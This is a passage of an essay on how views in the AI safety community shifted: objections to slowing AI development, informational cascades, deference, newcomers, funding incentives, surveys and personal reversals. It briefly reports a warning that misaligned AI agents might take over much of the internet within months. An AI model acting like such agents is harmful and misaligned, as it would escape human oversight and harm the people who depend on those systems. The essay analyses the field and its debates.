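| Developers would treat the idea as an attack | More than 1,200 of their employees asked for the means to slow down | Mostly refuted |
| Politicians would find extinction too weird | Prominent politicians took it up, and some proposed a ban | Lapsed as politics changed |
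| Nobody could use the extra time | Models became capable enough to be worth studying | Lapsed as AI changed |
| A company that stops will lose its lead | OpenAI stopped twice, for about two weeks or less each time | Hardly tested |
| Rival countries will not agree | America and China both rejected the September proposal | Still stands |

Grace was right about the developers, but they changed their minds after their own work frightened them, and campaigners may have had little to do with it. The remaining objections concern competition, and Anthropic has run the best test of them so far. It promised to stop, hoping that other companies would follow. Others introduced safety policies, but too few promised to stop, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise before keeping it would have required a large sacrifice.

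### What changed people's minds

Few of those who dismissed a slowdown before 2023 wrote down what would change their minds. Grace thought the subject had been close to taboo, so historians have to rely mostly on her account and Elmore's. Anthropic's policy was public and dated, which made its failure easy to see, but nobody could test a threshold that Anthropic itself could not measure.

If Amodei's account is accurate, he changed his mind mainly because of new evidence. Faster progress and the Hugging Face incident are both evidence about how dangerous it is to continue at full speed, and he could not have known about either in 2023. His general view has changed less than the headlines suggest. In 2023 his company, Anthropic, promised to pause once its models became dangerous, so it already thought that the time to slow down would come later.

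February's decision is harder to explain by evidence. Everyone in the debate had known about competition for years, and Anthropic had written an exception for it into its policy. The hostile politics dated from 2024 at the latest. The company had learned only about the trouble with measuring thresholds by trying, and that was as much a reason to choose clearer thresholds as to drop the promise. Self-interest is therefore more likely to be part of the explanation for February than for September, because dropping the promise relieved Anthropic of a burden. The September call had drawbacks for the company too, although a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would hurt it much less than pausing alone.

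Fashion may partly explain why others joined in so quickly. Three rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay soon after it appeared, and more than a thousand people signed the July letter at its launch. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training before Amodei published, and its staff had seen the incident first-hand.

Amodei has made predictions that people can check. In September he warned that a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. An earlier test comes in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to start training its next model. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, but he has not said publicly what would satisfy it.

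## Copying, deference, newcomers and money

The three rival chief executives who endorsed Amodei's slowdown in September 2026 may have found his arguments convincing, or they may have found it easier to speak once he had. Outsiders can't tell which. Opinion in a field can shift a lot without anyone changing their mind, whether because people copy one another, because new people arrive, or because of who pays the salaries.

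### How sensible people copy one another into a mistake

Copying can be rational for each person and still leave everyone wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose researchers must decide in turn whether a new safety technique is worth working on. Each has formed a private judgement that has a 70% chance of being right. They weigh it together with the choices already made, and flip a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

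1. The first researcher follows her own judgement.
2. The second does the same if his judgement agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, he is torn and flips a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them whatever she thinks. Their agreement is worth odds of about 3 to 1, while her own judgement is worth only 7 to 3.
4. Her choice therefore tells the fourth researcher nothing new. He is in the same position as she was, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him.

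If the first two researchers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The first two both choose correctly 59.5% of the time and both choose wrongly 19.5% of the time. The process restarts in the other 21% of cases, so the line eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 19.5 ÷ 79, or about 25%. The first researcher alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so adding a thousand followers lowers the error rate by only about five percentage points. If 11 researchers had judged independently and voted, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time.

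Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, and it is fragile as well as unreliable. Even if a thousand people agree, their agreement rests on two choices. If somebody publishes a contrary result no more reliable than one researcher's judgement, the next researcher with doubts will trust those doubts again, and later researchers may settle on the opposite answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues used cascades to explain why behaviour that looks firmly established can change suddenly after a little public news.

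Each researcher in this line uses the others' choices only as information, so strictly speaking none of them is following fashion. It becomes fashion if the tenth researcher treats the nine earlier choices as independent judgements. She will then be far too confident, and a small contrary result will no longer change her mind.

AI strategists usually publish their reasons, which ought to make cascades rarer, because readers can check an argument without relying on who else accepts it. But reasons are much harder to see when people choose jobs, when funders choose projects, or when rumours spread about what a company's staff believe.

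### Deference in AI safety

Deferring to others is sometimes reasonable. If 11 people have judged a question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, and they split eight to three, the odds are about 69 to 1 that the eight are right. A twelfth, equally reliable person who privately disagrees with the eight should still put the odds at about 30 to 1 in their favour. Deference makes sense when the others formed their views independently and either have seen evidence that she has not or have been right about similar questions before. If she defers, she should also report her own judgement, because otherwise the next person will count nine independent judgements in favour when there were only eight.

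Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought people in effective altruism had deferred too much about AI. In a 2020 online Q&A, he recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier that AGI would probably come soon and suddenly. People had wondered whether a student starting a doctorate in machine learning would finish in time to be useful. By 2020 the mood was calmer, and he doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. The rise of neural networks was hardly new either, since they had largely overtaken older methods by the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

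Garfinkel suspected that too few people had examined the classic arguments closely after Bostrom's book came out. He also agreed with another participant that people often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic the field's leading figures were. If so, some people were deferring to a consensus that did not exist. He said he was still confused about what had gone wrong, and that the calmer view might be the mistaken one.

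A colleague at the institute mostly did not recognise the change in mood, but remembered some bizarre deference. People would spend a long time interpreting a brief, cryptic remark they had heard third-hand from some supposed authority. There was once a stir because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning they expected AGI soon, although it was unclear who these people were or how soon they expected it. The colleague had also shared an office for months with people whose views seemed badly wrong, and had never discussed those views with them. Such conditions favour a cascade, because people heard conclusions without the reasons for them and those who disagreed kept quiet.

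### When new people bring the new view

Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a field hold some view. Over the next few years 300 people join, 240 of whom already hold it. Support rises from 20% to 65% without anyone changing their mind. Even if five of the original supporters gave up the view, support would still reach 64%. A historian who had only the two percentages might then conclude that evidence had persuaded the field, although the only people who changed their minds had given up the view.

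AI safety has grown fast enough for the influence of newcomers to matter. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, nearly two-thirds of the field in 2025 would have joined in the previous three years.

Garfinkel's colleague thought newcomers explained much of the earlier shift too. Most people with a considered opinion about takeoff or the chance of disaster in 2017 seemed to hold roughly the same one in 2020, but a younger generation had arrived who tended to agree with Christiano rather than MIRI. The colleague first put this down to their training in machine learning. Rohin Shah, one of the newcomers named as an example, replied that neither he nor the others had started in that field. Shah had studied programming languages, Adam Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Christiano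 had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all switched because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning was more promising.

Newcomers who looked at the evidence before choosing a side make the field as a whole better informed, even if its veterans have learned nothing. But newcomers may also adopt the opinions of whoever trains or hires them. Funders have a good deal of influence over this. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that he had come to take AI risk more seriously. Since his organisation supplied much of the field's money, his change of mind affected which newcomers could find work.

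The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a similar idea in life-science fields whose leading researchers had died early. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published markedly more. These outsiders built on different earlier work, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leadership while the leading researcher was alive.

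In an earlier version of their paper, which covered 452 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that outsiders' articles rose by an average of 8.6% after an eminent scientist died. This shows that eminent people hold back some good work, but not that a field has to wait for them to die. AI safety's founders have probably been easier to bypass than a dominant biologist. Newcomers who disagreed with MIRI did not need its approval, because they could join an AI company or find a funder who also disagreed with it.

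### Ngo's charge

The jobs at those companies came with good pay and influence. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that these rewards distorted the field's judgement. He says alignment researchers shied away from criticising powerful people and favoured arguments for what they already wanted to do. They usually justified a project by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Since nobody can observe that, they could imagine whichever alternative suited them best. Ngo's complaints about the hardware overhang and training on human feedback are both about justifications of this kind.

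Another of his examples is WebGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2021 to look things up on the internet. Ngo remembers one of its developers justifying it as alignment research, roughly because a model that can check its facts will be more honest. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to work on it. ChatGPT grew partly out of their work, and someone who was on the team later described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Leo Gao, who was also at OpenAI, says he told everyone involved at the time that the safety argument was obviously bad. His account, like Ngo's, is a recollection, but it suggests that people could see the problem without hindsight.

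Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing his essay, he went back to an old post questioning the community's silence about AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI, and he is horrified at how sycophantic he was.

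Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, describes how this can happen to honest people. He says their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, and hardly anyone decides to help kill everybody for money. Intelligence offers little protection, he adds, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. The reward can also be something other than money. One reader of Kulveit's essay remembered Dario Amodei staying up late to write code, excited to find that he might be very good at machine learning.

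Sam Marks of Anthropic gave the most direct reply. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, and that if those choices had made the world worse, he ought to change his own career. But he wanted the benefits of alignment research counted as carefully as the harms. He conceded that such accounts tend to make people who act look better, because the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of holding back.

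Ngo trusts nobody to do that calculation. He said he would rather people treated an appeal to an unobservable alternative as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it had shown integrity, for example by being willing to criticise an employer. Another commenter agreed that rationalisation was probably common but thought Ngo's rule would do more harm, because a rule strict enough to stop rationalisation would also stop many good projects and require a lot of conformity. This objection is strong, because everyone who wants to influence the future, including people who campaign for a pause, has to guess what would happen otherwise.

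A less cynical explanation is that people who expect AI to do most of the alignment research have a reason to worry less about speeding AI up, so they might have made the same choices without deceiving themselves. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where belief and reward favoured different choices. A reader suggested that Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton were such a case, because both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical research, which is surprising if people like them were drawn to power. Ngo replied that the rewards of working at an AI company diminish after a few years. He may be right, but if rewards explain both staying and leaving, his theory becomes harder to test. Lakatos made a similar criticism of Marxism, which he said had an explanation for every uprising.

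Someone else pointed out that Ngo's criticism had won him plenty of approval, so he might be following incentives too. That is true of nearly any successful critic and doesn't make him wrong. Ngo did revise his views when readers produced facts. He had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on how language models improve with size, but withdrew the accusation when he learned that the company had kept the results private for about six months. Another reader showed him that Yudkowsky had praised an early OpenAI paper on training with human feedback. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

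### Working for Anthropic, or hoping for its money

The pressures Ngo describes now come largely from one company, because so many skilled safety researchers work at Anthropic. Ngo points out that none of them has publicly resigned over the company's decision to advance the AI frontier. Their silence could mean that they are afraid to speak, have got used to each small step, or agree with the company.

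Researchers elsewhere may also come to depend on it. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An estimate from before the company went public valued the pledge at about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever distributed. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* predicted that such money would go to people who already had status or who wined and dined the donors. New graduates would then go where the jobs were. If that happens, Anthropic's view of AI could spread through the field as newcomers join, even if no one changes their mind.

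Some people who work at AI companies still give inconvenient advice. Marks wrote that speeding up a favourite AI developer is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He instead recommended several independent and government organisations, along with the companies' safety teams, and warned job-seekers that a company's staff might exaggerate how much good a new employee would do.

### What surveys can and cannot show

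*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports the results of interviews with 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
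| Helping to create the three leading AI companies | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and the public | 3 |

These are minimum figures, because the interviews did not all cover the same topics. Several people blamed MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer. Evan Hubinger defended it against the most common complaint, saying that a few years earlier there had been no capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. If he is right, some of the nine were treating a change in circumstances as an old mistake.

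Four of the 17 interviewees thought a "hard takeoff" likely and one thought it unlikely, although the field had supposedly given up the idea by then. But the term covered anything from hours to months, and one interviewee who stressed the moment when AI can do AI research expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Ngo, one of the 17, already thought the movement was too keen on money and influence. He worked at OpenAI at the time, so he held part of his later view while he still had something to lose by it.

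A single round of interviews cannot show people changing their minds, but repeated surveys are a little more informative. AI Impacts asked published AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The estimate moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably changed many minds. But the later survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, so the 13-year shift reflects a change in who was surveyed as well as changes of opinion. Most respondents to the later survey were also not safety researchers.

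Only a panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, can separate the two. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left a gap of more than a hundredfold. This was a small experiment on people with settled opinions, but it is a reason to be suspicious when a large part of a field seems to be persuaded by an argument within months. In 2025 the institute also began asking the same few hundred experts about AI every month, which should eventually show who changes their mind and when.

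### Good forecasts and bad plans

A better reason people defer to someone is that the person has been right before. But these people's records at predicting what AI will do have been very different from their records at deciding what to do about it.

| Who | Forecast | Result | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Existing methods could lead to AGI, and takeoff would be gradual | Largely right so far | Train models on human feedback as a step towards better oversight | Companies kept the step, and the better methods are mostly missing |
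| Yudkowsky | More than a 16% chance of AI gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Did better than Christiano's 8% | Have a careful project build a limited AI for a pivotal act | MIRI gave up hope of it |
| Jan Leike, then at DeepMind | AGI in about six years, from 2019 | Too early, but he expected faster progress than nearly all his colleagues | Use AI to do alignment research | Undecided |

Ngo thinks that people confused the two records in Christiano's case. Christiano had joined OpenAI, where others were doing the same work for quite different reasons. When his forecasts came true, people took this as evidence for the company's whole strategy. Christiano did not correct them by criticising OpenAI publicly while he worked there, though Ngo admits that he himself and most of his colleagues did no better.

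Someone who recommends building language models for the sake of safety has to predict how rivals, investors and her own employer will respond, as well as how the models will improve. A good record of forecasting AI progress is therefore a reason to believe a strategist's predictions about AI, but a much weaker reason to adopt her strategy.

### Reversals that cost their authors something

Money and status don't explain every change of mind, because some people have changed theirs against their own interests. Soares admitted in 2020 that MIRI's main research had failed, when few outsiders could have known. Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He had joined to work on governance but lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Its exit papers required him to promise never to criticise it, and he refused, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85%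 of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public.

Geoffrey Irving's case is less clear. He had helped build large language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, hoping that the benefits for safety would outweigh the harm of speeding AI up. He then left to work for the British government's AI safety institute. He still thought the arguments for his old work were correct in many cases, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day" and no longer wanted to depend on them. Ngo gives him only a little credit, because a government job brings another kind of power.

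Kulveit points out that cases like Kokotajlo's get attention partly because the person first chose to join a lab. People listened to Kokotajlo's warnings because he was a former OpenAI employee. If he had seen the problem sooner and never joined, he would have had trouble getting noticed. One alignment researcher in the same discussion says he could very likely earn ten times his income by working on capabilities. He has not done so, and because he has no decision to reverse, he will not appear in any history of people who changed their minds.
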